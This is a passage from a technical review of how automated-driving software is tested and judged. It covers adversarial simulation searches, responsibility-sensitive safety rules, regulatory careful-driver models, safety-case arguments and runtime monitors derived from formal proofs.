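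The tests used openpilot 0.8.6 and Autoware 1.14.0, which are both old versions. The results are good evidence that lawful driving can expose faults in complete driving programs, but they do not show whether current releases have the same faults.

### Is a guided search worth the effort?

Acero chooses the adversary's moves one at a time. It divides the area the adversary could reach next into a grid, tries a command for each cell, and keeps the command that lowers the ego vehicle's score the most. For the next move, it searches in the direction that worked before. Driving software stores earlier sensor data, so after each trial the simulator has to restart and replay everything up to that point, which makes the search slow.

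For comparison, Song and colleagues ran a version that obeyed the same constraints but ignored the score. They report its success rate as 1.4%, but also as 16 of 700 tests, which is 2.3%. Acero's rate was 4.9%, so using the score made each test two to three and a half times as likely to succeed.

However, a guided openpilot test took 251 seconds, while an unguided one would take only about 12. In the simpler scenes, about 10% of the guided openpilot tests found a failure, or one every 41 minutes. Unguided tests would match that rate if only one in 200 found a failure, so a random search may find more openpilot failures per hour. Guidance makes more sense for Autoware, because starting the software takes more than five minutes with either method.

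The choice of optimizer also affects which attacks a search finds. *D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) tests adaptive cruise control in a simulated line of four cars. The adversary drives the first car and can only speed up or slow down. It succeeds if two of the cars behind it collide and it isn't part of the crash. Because the optimizer chooses all the adversary's speed changes for a run together, it can find attacks that begin with a harmless-looking move. Acero could easily miss these because it always picks the command that looks most dangerous at the time.

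They compared two optimizers. *Bayesian optimization* builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the adversary's actions and uses it to pick the next run. The *cross-entropy method* draws a batch of runs at random and shifts later draws towards the runs that scored best. Each optimizer had 100 simulations for every combination of speed and following distance.

| Start of the run | Crashes found by Bayesian optimization | Crashes found by cross-entropy |
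|---|---|---|
| Cars at rest | 1,594 | 369 |
| Cars at a steady speed | 1,840 | 869 |

With the same cars, controller and number of simulations, one optimizer found up to four times as many crashes as the other. A count of failures is therefore a poor measure of vehicle safety unless every vehicle compared is tested with the same search. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues think 100 simulations were too few for the cross-entropy method.

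Most of the crashes happened when the cars were following at 7 to 9 m, a distance they cover in less than half a second at 20 m/s. With the limits from the motorway example, the RSS formula requires 43 m at this speed, so we would expect crashes at these shorter distances. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues suggest a distance of at least 11 m, at which the attacks were least successful. They base this on a search that found few attacks, which is weaker evidence than the proof that none exist at 43 m within the stated limits.

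The tests used a simple cruise control that keeps the same distance at every speed, so the figures do not carry over to commercial systems. The paper's point about scale still applies to those systems. An attack that works against a program can be repeated against every car that runs it, with much the same outcome, while an attack on a human driver has unpredictable results.

### Failures without an adversary

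Li and colleagues designed their tests so that the ego vehicle always had a safe option. They tested four open-source autopilots: Baidu's Apollo, a later version of Autoware, and the ones supplied with the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. In each test, the vehicle had to decide whether to wait or go when merging, changing lanes, or crossing at a yield sign or traffic light.

The vehicle under test always started far enough away to stop, so waiting was safe. The researchers then calculated when going was safe too. Suppose Apollo is waiting at a yield sign and has to cross 24 m of junction. From a standstill this takes about 5.4 seconds, and a car at the speed limit of 80 km/h covers 120 m in that time. Apollo can safely cross if the nearest approaching car is at least that far away and there is room to stop beyond the junction. The tests concentrated on distances near these thresholds.

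| Situation | Tests | Tests with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 4,687 | 781 (17%) |
| Changing lanes | 5,967 | 1,282 (21%) |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 3,622 | 1,819 (50%) |
| Crossing at a traffic light | 230 | 80 (35%) |

Overall, 3,962 of 14,506 tests (27.3%) revealed a defect. Of these, 1,405 were collisions. The rest were software failures, cars that got stuck halfway through a lane change, and breaches of traffic rules, such as stopping inside a junction. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary driving because the tests were chosen to be difficult.

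An autopilot also drove the approaching car. It was not set up to cause a crash, and it often slowed down to let the ego vehicle in. In about two thirds of the collisions, the approaching car ran into the ego vehicle, which makes the approaching car responsible under the study's rule. Those crashes still reveal a problem with the autopilots, since they drove both cars, but they cannot all count as faults of the ego vehicle.

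### Which crashes count?

An unrestricted adversary can cause crashes that no driver could avoid. Such crashes refute a claim that the ego vehicle will never collide, but they don't help a developer find faults in its software. Several search tools published in 2026 try to exclude them.

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the adversary's motions while the scene is unfolding. Every half second, a model of recorded traffic proposes the 20 most likely next motions for the adversary. SaFeR picks the one that brings the adversary closest to the ego vehicle without, by its estimate, making a collision unavoidable. The estimate comes from a neural network, trained on 300,000 simulated encounters, that approximates the value function of a pursuit game.

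To check the results, Cui and colleagues gave control of the ego vehicle to a planner that reacts to other cars. It avoided a collision in 86.5% of the scenes based on Waymo data, compared with only 52.7% without the filter. The remaining 13.5% are hard to interpret because either the planner missed an escape or the network wrongly judged that one existed. SaFeR also cannot guarantee that every scene is survivable, because it has to choose a motion even when all 20 seem to make a collision unavoidable.

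Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, judge the adversary's conduct instead. They discard a crash if the adversary cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance, or ran into the ego vehicle from behind. An adversary first learns by trial and error to cause crashes that pass this check. A second search then replays its actions from different starting positions and speeds. Together they found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the learning adversary alone. An earlier method did worse than both because it rewarded valid and invalid crashes equally.

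Whether an adversary's behavior counts as fair depends on how safe distance is defined. Dynasto's formula uses a reaction time of 0.2 seconds for the ego vehicle and braking of 5 m/s² for both cars, and adds a margin of 5 m. At 25 m/s, an adversary can cut in 10 m ahead and brake fully, and this still counts as fair. An ego vehicle that takes half a second to react travels 12.5 m before it starts to brake, so it hits the adversary, and Dynasto counts the crash as the ego vehicle's failure. If the formula used a reaction time of half a second, the same cut-in would be unfair.

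CARS, the tool by Xiao and colleagues, judges each crash by replaying it with a careful model driver. Under the paper's formula, a crash counts against the software only if the model driver avoids it. One sentence on the project page gives the opposite rule, that a scenario is kept only if the model driver "still fails to avoid impact". That sentence is almost certainly a mistake, because the formula matches both a caption on the same page and the results, in which 362 of 408 crashes (88.7%) are attributed to the software. Under the opposite rule, CARS would have kept the other 46 crashes, which are the least informative for a developer.

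The percentage also depends on the model driver. It is 79.7% with a Japanese model and 97.1% with one based on RSS. All three models avoid the crash in 73.8% of cases. With traffic from a German roundabout, the main model's figure falls to 57.5%. Xiao and colleagues say this is because the model driver can only brake, which is less useful when cars approach from the side.

None of these three studies tested a complete driving system. SaFeR and CARS used research planners that receive the positions of other cars directly, and Dynasto used two small controllers in a two-dimensional simulator. The studies show how to make a search more informative, but they found no faults in software that drives on public roads.

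### When a search finds nothing

In 1,000 tests, Acero never made Autoware enter a restricted area. The tests started from random positions and speeds, so we can be 95% confident that Acero would succeed from fewer than 0.3% of such starts. But this bound depends on Acero as well as Autoware, and a better search might succeed more often. In the D4+ tests, the cross-entropy method alone would have missed most of the crashes that Bayesian optimization found.

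Song and colleagues give a better reason to trust the result, which is that Autoware plans its route before it sets off and changes it only if it receives a new destination. The adversary therefore has little opportunity to divert it. If this description of the software is accurate, it supports the claim more strongly than many more tests would.

The later version of Autoware showed no defects in 381 lane-change tests because it never changed lanes, even when the road was clear.

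Li and colleagues hoped to cover a wide range of situations with a few tests, since an autopilot that handles the most difficult case correctly should also handle easier ones. This works only if autopilots behave consistently, and some did not. When merging at 15 m/s, Apollo went ahead of a car 70 m away, waited for one at 100 m, and went ahead again at 160 m. All four autopilots could also behave differently when a test was repeated. To get reproducible results, Li and colleagues fixed the order in which Autoware's components run, turned off parallel processing in Apollo, and fixed the settings that the other two choose at random. Their tests therefore cover only part of what the software can do.

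Apollo's collisions while merging show how easily a search can miss a fault. Only eight of 1,002 tests ended in a collision, all with Apollo starting from a standstill, the approaching car 90 m away and the road ahead clear for at least 90 m. Apollo waited when the approaching car was 85 m away and merged safely when it was 95 m away. Li and colleagues first varied this distance in steps of 40 m, and Apollo waited at 80 m and merged safely at 120 m. They found the collisions because their method adds tests wherever the decision changes from waiting to going.

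## Is a vehicle safe if every collision is someone else's fault?

Search tools need a rule for deciding which crashes count against the software, and regulators, insurers and courts need one after a real crash. RSS defines fault mathematically, so that a vehicle is responsible for a crash only if it broke a stated rule. Regulators mostly ask whether a careful and competent human driver would have avoided the crash. A vehicle can injure someone and still meet either standard.

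### Who is to blame, and from when

RSS calls a situation *dangerous* when two cars are too close both along and across the road. The 83.2 m gap in the motorway example is a safe distance along the road. The safe distance across it allows both cars to accelerate towards each other during the response time ρ, then brake sideways until neither is approaching the other, with a small margin μ left over. If one car drifts at speed w towards another that drives straight, the distance is

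d_side = μ + wρ + aρ² + [(w + aρ)² + (aρ)²] / (2b)

where a is the sideways acceleration and b the sideways braking.

The *blame time*, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues later renamed the danger threshold, is the moment when the situation becomes dangerous. From then on, each car must make its *proper response*, which depends on which distance became unsafe last. The car behind must brake if it was the gap along the road, and the cars must stop moving towards each other if it was the gap across the road. A car that fails to respond properly is responsible for any collision that follows.

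In the earlier example, a car cuts in 10 m ahead of the ego vehicle while both travel at 30 m/s. It starts in the next lane, with 1.75 m between the cars' sides. It accelerates sideways at 1 m/s², then brakes at 8 m/s² once it is in front. Here ρ is 0.5 seconds, a and b are both 1 m/s², and μ is 0.1 m.

| Time since the newcomer began to move across | Situation | Who is breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|
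| 0 s | Too close along the road, but not across it | Nobody |
| 0.7 s | Sides 1.5 m apart, now too close: the blame time | Nobody yet |
| 1.2 s | Response time is over, and the newcomer keeps coming | The newcomer |
| 1.9 s | The newcomer is in front and brakes at 8 m/s² | The newcomer, and the ego vehicle if it neglects an available escape |
| 3.4 s, if the newcomer never brakes | The ego vehicle has braked at 4 m/s² since 1.2 s, and the gap is safe again | Nobody; keeping the gap is now the ego vehicle's job |

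A further rule requires the ego vehicle to avoid a crash when another car has failed to respond properly, if it can do so without causing another crash. Suppose it starts braking at 4 m/s² after 1.2 seconds. If it brakes no harder when the newcomer brakes, it hits the newcomer about 3 seconds later. If it can brake at 8 m/s² and does so within half a second, it stops with about 14 m to spare. An ego vehicle that could brake this hard would therefore share responsibility for the crash if it kept braking gently.

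The escape must respect the ego vehicle's obligations to everyone else, so the vehicle may not swerve into a third car's path. The escape also only has to work if the other car carries on as it is, with the same acceleration until it stops. This is a much weaker requirement than handling the worst case in a pursuit game.

An early version of the rules had no such duty and based blame only on the state of the two cars at the blame time. Both were to blame for an unsafe cut-in, unless one was moving sideways no faster than the other and was clearly closer to the centre of the lane, in which case only the other was to blame. Under that version, the ego vehicle here would have been cleared even if it had never braked.

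Some collisions are nobody's fault under RSS. Suppose the ego vehicle follows a car that swerves at the last moment to reveal a stationary one, and the ego vehicle hits the stationary car because it has no room to swerve. It was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front of it. The car that swerved broke the rules but took no part in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that responsibility is unclear in this case. They accept this because the ego vehicle would otherwise have to stay far enough back to stop for a hidden obstacle. That distance is about 45 m at 30 m/s, even with very strong braking, and drivers often follow more closely.

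### What a careful driver would have avoided

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. The text published by UNECE, the UN commission responsible for it, says that such a system must avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in and left too short a gap. The system must also avoid a slower car that cuts in at a steady speed, if its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision is more than

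v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. At this limit, a vehicle that reacts in 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² slows to the other car's speed just as the gap between them closes. At a difference of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m.

Neither requirement covers the cut-in followed by hard braking, because the vehicle cutting in leaves too short a gap and then doesn't hold its speed. For situations outside the specific requirements, the original 2021 text, as reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, requires performance at least equal to that of "a competent and careful human driver". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly calls for safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and the roads become safer overall.

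To make the phrase usable, Regulation 157 includes two computer models of such a driver. As *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains, they separate preventable scenarios, in which an automated system is expected to avoid an accident, from unpreventable ones. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, describe how each responds to a cut-in:

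| | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| When it reacts | 1.15 seconds after the other car strays more than 0.375 m from its lane centre (0.4 to perceive the risk, 0.75 to brake) | When its measures of risk rise above zero |
| Condition for braking | Less than 2 seconds to collision | None beyond the risk itself; more risk means harder braking |
| Hardest braking | 7.6 m/s² | 4 m/s² as a precaution, 6 m/s² if a crash is imminent |
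| Steering | None | None |

In the worked cut-in example, the threshold model's reaction time ends after 2 seconds, but the simulated car does not brake yet because the two cars' speeds are still too similar. It starts braking at 2.4 seconds, when the time to collision drops below 2 seconds, and hits the car that cut in at about 3.7 seconds, so the crash counts as unpreventable. RSS is often criticized for excusing too much, but it would require an ego vehicle with good brakes to avoid this crash.

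Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. In each, another car had cut in and the driver behind had braked in time. They removed the driver's braking, held the car at constant speed and let a model take over. The threshold model crashed in three cases, so those crashes count as unpreventable by its standard, although ordinary volunteers had prevented them. The fuzzy model generally braked much earlier than the real drivers, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements.

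The sample is small and contains only drivers who avoided a crash, some of whom may have been lucky. It also leaves out those who did so by steering, since the models can't steer. But a benchmark for careful drivers should never do worse than the drivers in this sample. The choice of model can determine whether a manufacturer is at fault, just as it changed how many CARS crashes counted against the software.

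### A benchmark with human weaknesses

A newer model chooses between braking and steering. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, built it at Delft University of Technology and Waymo on a theory from neuroscience which holds that people act to minimize surprise. The simulated driver works in repeated steps:

1. It estimates the other car's distance and speed from how large the car looks and how fast its image grows. It misses growth below a threshold, as people do.
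2. It imagines many possible paths for the other car, favouring those that follow the rules of the road until the car's behaviour suggests otherwise.
3. It scores its current plan against these paths. A plan that leads towards a collision produces surprise, which accumulates over time.
4. When the surprise reaches a threshold, it searches a limited number of new plans and picks the best. Moving a foot between the pedals takes another 0.2 seconds.

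This makes the reaction time depend on the situation. In one run at 15 m/s, a car 1.5 seconds ahead braked hard, and the simulated driver began to slow after 1.4 seconds. The researchers tuned the model by hand on braking lead cars and on oncoming cars that strayed across the road. They then tested it with the same settings on cars that failed to yield at a junction.

The oncoming cars show why such a model is hard to use as a standard. When the other car headed straight for them at a shallow angle, most people in a driving simulator crashed. The model crashed in 82.3% of its runs because it kept predicting that the other car would return to its own lane, and it did not find a convincing escape until too late. When the researchers had it evaluate ten times as many plans, the figure fell to 51.6%. A driver that plans more thoroughly could therefore have avoided many of these crashes, and a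 computer might reasonably be expected to plan that thoroughly.

Waymo (2026) calls its version ReD, for "Reference Driver", and uses it to judge how well its vehicles avoid crashes. Its earlier model, NIEON, represented an attentive, unimpaired driver but focused on when that driver would react. ReD also simulates what the driver does next, and can show the driver avoiding a conflict before it begins. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use and is working with regulators and standards bodies on how to apply such models. Arkady Zgonnikov, one of the Delft researchers, said in IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026) that the model could help set clear, measurable requirements for manufacturers.

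Two questions need answers before a regulator could use the model that way. The published model reproduces how people behave in experiments, which does not establish how a careful and competent driver ought to behave. Its runs also vary, so it gives a probability of a crash rather than a yes-or-no answer, and somebody would have to decide whether a crash counts as preventable if the model avoids it in 18% of runs. Four of the paper's seven authors work for Waymo, so that decision should not be left to the company.

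### Does safety mean not causing harm?

David Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, argues that safety proofs should address fault. He says we call people safe drivers when they drive defensively, even though someone else could still crash into them, and concludes that safety among many agents means guaranteeing that one's own behaviour does not cause harm. His blueprint combines a verified operating system, measured failure rates for the sensors, and simple, provable code that stops a neural network from breaking the RSS rules.

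The post drew several objections. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich argued that safety in an open world cannot be proved, because a car will meet things that nobody anticipated, from toddlers and kangaroos to new kinds of scooter. Manheim agreed in general but thought this did not affect the narrower claim about not causing accidents. Dietterich's position seems stronger, because a car that fails to recognize something unfamiliar and drives into it has caused the collision. Manheim's argument covers this case only by assuming a known failure rate for perception, which nobody can measure for objects that have never appeared in a test. At Dietterich's suggestion, Manheim added "modulo assumptions" to the post's title.

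Another commenter doubted that provable code could restrain a neural network without making the car useless. Pek and Althoff's recorded commuter drives give some reason for optimism, since their verifier rejected very few of a human driver's plans. But their result, like Manheim's, relies on other people obeying the law.

The sharpest criticism was that people care about outcomes rather than responsibility. The post originally said that cars obeying RSS would only have accidents if their sensors were wrong. A commenter pointed out that this was false, and Manheim changed "have" to "cause". He replied that if a system is safe only when no harm occurs around it, the only safe system is one powerful enough to control everybody else. He is right about driving, where no vehicle can guarantee that it will avoid a collision, because a car trapped between two others in a single lane gets hit whatever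 it does.

But the same commenter also objected that RSS treats pedestrians too simply, and this is a serious problem because a car can hit one without being at fault. He first claimed that the rules never mention pedestrians, which is wrong. The RSS paper gives them priority on residential streets, and requires cars to brake even for people without priority if they step out at a safe distance. The difficulty is that the rules rely on assumptions about how pedestrians will move. The paper assumes that someone standing by a residential street might accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow to a stop at the same rate, covering 0.5 m in total. A car must be able to stay outside that distance while it responds.

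Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h along a narrow street and will pass 1 m from a woman at the kerb. She steps out when it is 17 m away and keeps walking at 1.4 m/s. The car brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second and hits her at about 20 km/h. It kept the required distance until she moved, and it did all it could afterwards. She is responsible, because she didn't stop. Most people would say the car should have been going more slowly.

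Manheim answers that human drivers also hit people who step out without warning, and we do not call all those drivers unsafe. This is partly fair, but a careful human slows down near a child because the child may not behave responsibly. A developer could require the vehicle to do the same by assuming that pedestrians keep walking. The proof would then cover the woman at the kerb, but the vehicle would have to drive much more slowly.

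A fault-based standard also treats a vehicle that often brakes hard unnecessarily the same as one that drives smoothly. RSS lets the car in front brake at any rate up to the assumed limit, with or without a reason, and holds the car behind responsible if it hits the car in front. A vehicle could therefore be hit from behind repeatedly without ever being at fault.

Crash statistics can show whether a car avoids blame by provoking other drivers into crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often per mile. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, so their low rate of causing crashes did not come from provoking other drivers into hitting them. Overall, their rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower. The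 researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The data also come from ordinary traffic, in which few people were trying to cause a crash.

### Taking advantage of a vehicle that yields

Other road users may behave differently once they know that a vehicle always gives way. When a driver pushes in front of a human driver, there is some probability, q, that the human won't brake. If C is the loss the driver pushing in would suffer in a crash, pushing in is worthwhile only when the benefit exceeds q × C. With a vehicle that brakes every time, q is close to zero, so even a small benefit is enough.

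That would undermine limits taken from recorded traffic, because a proof guarantees only that collisions happen no more often than drivers exceed those limits. Drivers in the recordings were mostly dealing with other humans. If drivers cut in dangerously ten times as often on a vehicle that yields, the maximum collision rate the proof guarantees is ten times higher.

Manheim distinguishes attacks that cause crashes from those that make a car pull over or wait, which he considers a nuisance rather than a safety issue. After the motorway cut-in, the nuisance is only a 2.4-second delay, as the ego vehicle drops back 73 m to restore its 83.2 m gap. But it must brake to do so, and a driver following too closely may then run into it. The person who cut in has driven away, and under RSS the driver behind is responsible for any injuries.

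In San Francisco in 2023, activists stopped Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which was merely a nuisance. In 2024 a crowd set fire to an empty Waymo car. Later that year two men stood in front of another Waymo car and pestered the woman inside for her phone number while the car waited for them to move. No collision occurred and the car did nothing wrong, but its caution kept her there. A human driver might have reversed or edged forward. Neither a no-collision claim nor a claim about fault covers a passenger in a vehicle that cannot leave.

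The law offers some protection against deliberate crashes. Manheim notes that an attacker who obeys every traffic rule can still face charges as serious as attempted murder, and that insurance does not cover intentional acts. These consequences may deter people who expect to be identified, but they cannot stop a collision in progress.

Formal rules for assigning blame are most useful against fraud. Cutting in and braking hard is a familiar way to stage a collision for insurance money, because people tend to blame the driver behind. A log of both cars' positions would show that the danger began with the cut-in. If the fraudster waits until the gap is safe again before braking, the cars won't collide, provided the ego vehicle responds properly and the fraudster brakes no harder than the assumed 8 m/s². If the fraudster brakes harder than that, the cars may collide. The fraudster would be responsible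 under RSS, but the ego vehicle's passengers could still be hurt.

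## What do these proofs contribute to a safety case?

The theorem about following distance assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². A fraudster who brakes harder does not disprove the theorem, but anyone deciding whether a vehicle that relies on it may use public roads needs to know how often cars brake harder than that. The answer should be in the vehicle's *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) shows how a formal proof can supply part of that evidence.

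### One claim written out

The claim that an ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s on a motorway will not run into the car it is following rests on the theorem that Strauss and Mitsch proved in KeYmaera X. With the numbers from the motorway example, the theorem guarantees that the cars never touch if the initial gap is at least 83.2 m and every condition in this table holds.

| Condition | Value in the example | Evidence it needs | What can settle it |
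|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car's hardest braking | 8 m/s² | Recorded braking, or the limits of tyres | Measurement |
| Ego vehicle's weakest emergency braking | 4 m/s² | Brake tests on the worst permitted surface; inspection of tyres and brakes | Measurement |
| Total delay before braking | 0.5 s | Timing analysis of the software; timed tests of sensors and brakes | Proof for the software, measurement for the rest |
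| Ego vehicle's acceleration during the delay | 3 m/s² at most | A limit in the code; tests that the motor respects it | Proof for the code, measurement for the motor |
| Detection of the lead car | Always | Recordings in which people have marked every vehicle | Measurement |
| Measured gap and speeds | Exact | Comparison with better instruments | Measurement |
| Road layout and other traffic | One flat, straight lane; nobody cuts in | Limits on where the vehicle may drive; a separate analysis of cut-ins | Both |
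| Software | Behaves like the controller in the model | Verification of the code | Mostly proof |

The theorem proves that no collision can occur if all these conditions hold. No amount of testing could establish this for every pair of speeds and every sequence of braking, as the theorem does. Whether the conditions hold depends mostly on brakes, sensors and people, so checking them requires measurement.

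One condition, that the sensors are exact, is certainly false. The developer can correct for this by putting the worst sensor errors into the formula. If the sensors may overstate the gap by 1 m and the lead car's speed by 1 m/s, and understate the ego vehicle's speed by 0.5 m/s, the measured gap must be at least 92 m instead of 83.2 m. Adding distance does not help if the sensors miss a car altogether.

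### Combining a proof with failure rates

A proof gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas safety targets are usually rates. Krook and colleagues connect the two in an example about pedestrians. They use Swedish injury data to set an acceptable average time between collisions for each range of impact speeds, from 100,000 hours for impacts below 10 km/h to a billion hours for those above 40 km/h. They also assume that a situation in which the car could hit a pedestrian arises once every 1,000 hours on urban roads at 50 km/h. The target for impacts below 10 km/h is therefore met if at most one in 100 of these situations ends in such an impact.

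The developer first ignores this 1% and proves that no impact at all can occur in the model. The 1% then becomes a budget for the model being wrong:

P(impact) ≤ P(sensing violates its assumptions) + P(planning does) + P(braking does)

The inequality holds even if the failures tend to happen together. The proof covers every combination of errors within the permitted tolerance, so nobody needs to know how they are distributed. Developers can check sensing largely against recorded data, and the results stay valid when the planning software changes, unlike mileage statistics for the whole vehicle.

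However, the proof does not show how fast the impact will be when an assumption fails. At most one encounter in a million is allowed to end in an impact above 40 km/h. Unless the developer has separate evidence that failures lead only to slower impacts, all three components together must meet that stricter limit. Showing a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 encounters without a failure, but showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million. At one encounter per 1,000 hours, that is 3 billion hours of ordinary driving. Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from staged or simulated encounters, and the developer would have to argue that these resemble real ones.

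The inequality also has no term for other people's behavior. The model limits how fast a pedestrian can move, but Krook and colleagues assume this limit without evidence and say that a developer must validate it for the roads in question. The developer cannot leave out a term for other people's behavior because, as *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) points out, ensuring future safety is impossible without assumptions about other vehicles.

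In the motorway claim, this term may be the largest. Cars ahead brake harder than 8 m/s² slightly more often than once in 100 hours, by the less favourable of De Gelder and Op den Camp's two estimates. Data from ordinary traffic don't show how often deliberate attacks occur, so the developer must either use the physical limit on braking or state that the claim excludes such attacks.

### Ice, hills and worn brakes

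Grip affects two of the conditions in the table, the lead car's hardest braking and the ego vehicle's weakest. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined what happens to the RSS distance when grip varies. Intel, whose subsidiary Mobileye developed RSS, supported the research. On a downhill slope at angle θ, with friction coefficient μ, a car can brake at no more than

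g (μ cos θ − sin θ)

A downhill slope reduces the force pressing the tyres onto the road, and gravity pulls the car forwards. To brake at 4 m/s², a car needs a friction coefficient μ of at least 0.41 on the flat and 0.47 on a 6% downhill slope. With μ = 0.1, as on ice, a car going down a 10% slope cannot slow down at all, so no gap is large enough if the car ahead has stopped.

Overheated brakes, worn tyres or wet brake discs can weaken the ego vehicle's braking. The lead car may brake unusually hard because its owner has fitted better tyres or its driver can press the pedal harder. Even on the same stretch of road, the lead car's wheels may be on a track cleared of snow while the ego vehicle's, slightly to one side, are on ice.

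Koopman and colleagues calculated the required gap for two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with half a second's delay. Each figure is for the worst case within the stated ranges of braking, in multiples of gravity:

| Lead car can brake at | Ego vehicle brakes at 0.05–0.1 g | Ego vehicle brakes at 0.3–0.4 g | Ego vehicle brakes at 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 g | 621 m | 25.7 m | 2.2 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695 m | 100 m | 40.5 m |
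| More than 1 g | 727 m | 132 m | 72.4 m |

The last row has no upper limit on the lead car's braking, so it gives the distances needed behind a car that stops instantly. A vehicle that always allowed for the worst case would stay 727 m behind the car in front, even on a dry summer day.

To avoid this, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the vehicle's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it may drive itself, into many small regions. One might be a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 miles an hour. Each region has its own limits and its own proof, and engineers can test its worst case on a track. The remaining uncertainty is whether the vehicle has chosen the right region. It would choose using the available evidence, such as a forecast of frost with a bridge ahead. If a ball rolled into the street, the vehicle would slow right down because a child may follow.

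The vehicle has to change regions early. Suppose it is 40.5 m behind the lead car on a dry road and learns that there may be ice ahead, where it could brake at only 0.05 g. Even if it slows to 20 m/s while the lead car continues at 25 m/s, it needs a gap of about 450 m in case the lead car brakes with good grip. Opening that gap takes about 80 seconds. If the vehicle first detects the ice by skidding, changing regions does not help. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of these transitions to future work.

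### Can anyone prove safety in an open world?

Dividing up the operating conditions helps only with conditions that somebody has thought of. Thomas Dietterich's objection that safety in an open world cannot be proved concerns the conditions nobody has thought of. Software can estimate its errors on objects like those in its training data. To recognize that an object is new, it needs an internal representation that separates the unfamiliar from the familiar, and Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee such a representation. For example, software might classify the rider of a new type of electric scooter as a pedestrian, and the proof would then use a maximum speed that the rider can exceed.

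Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, makes a broader criticism in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), a talk about AI safety in general. A proof needs a model of the world, and somebody must then show that the model matches reality. "You haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit," he said. He would rather people spent the time listing specific threats and asking why each one would or wouldn't cause harm, but he still wants formal verification to be one method among several.

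For following distance, moving the problem is worthwhile. It is very hard to determine directly how often a vehicle will hit the car in front, but engineers can measure how hard it can brake on wet asphalt in an afternoon on a test track. The model has only a few quantities, and engineers know how to measure most of them. The criticism that a proof only moves the problem is much stronger for perception and for other people's behaviour, where the new questions are nearly as hard as the original one.

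Dietterich suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", which means that a proof should always come with an explicit list of its assumptions. Researchers could then measure progress by how far they shrink the list. Assuming that sensors may be off by 1 m, rather than that they are exact, is progress of this kind, though it requires a longer gap. But an explicit list can still be incomplete. Before Roohi and colleagues examined RSS, its published proof omitted the possibility that a car's information might be out of date.

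He also argued that safety needs maintenance after a vehicle goes into service. Someone must look for near misses, find their causes and change the design. Citing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, he said budget cuts and staff turnover are often the biggest threat to this work.

### Checking the assumptions while driving

The vehicle can check some of the assumptions itself. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that a proof about a model applies to a real system only as far as the model is adequate. It addresses this limit with ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer that derives a *monitor* from the proved model, which is a formula that compares measurements with what the model permits. The theorem prover does the difficult reasoning in advance, so the car only has to evaluate the formula using its measurements.

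For the following-distance theorem, the monitor checks that both cars keep to their limits and that the ego vehicle brakes as required, or has stopped, whenever the gap is too short. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s with a gap of 80 m, and the ego vehicle's software requests gentle braking at 1 m/s². The monitor rejects the request because the gap is less than 83.2 m, so the theorem requires braking of at least 4 m/s². In simulation, Strauss and Mitsch tested a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one time step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that moment, and braking then would have prevented the crash.

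A monitor can also detect that the lead car has exceeded its braking limit. If the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² when the gap is 83.2 m, braking at 4 m/s² may not be enough. An ego vehicle that responds to the alarm by braking at 6 m/s² stops 30 m short of the lead car, even if it was still accelerating during the half-second delay. This requires enough grip. If the tyres can deliver at most 4 m/s², the ego vehicle may still crash a few seconds after the alarm.

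*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that can observe only part of their state. But a monitor still cannot compare the model with a car that no sensor has detected.

Ishii used a hand-built version of the method in the 2026 study of Autoware's path-following software. The proof covers a simplified vehicle that steers towards a point on its planned path. The monitor checks whether the real software, running in simulation, satisfies the proof's conditions. Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo with two simulators, one simple and one with more detailed physics. The runs yielded thousands of short stretches of driving, each ending near a target point. These are the results for a tolerance of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed:

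| Result | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions held, and the car reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Conditions held, but the car missed the target | 0% | 0% |
| A condition failed during the stretch | 6.8% | 11.5% |
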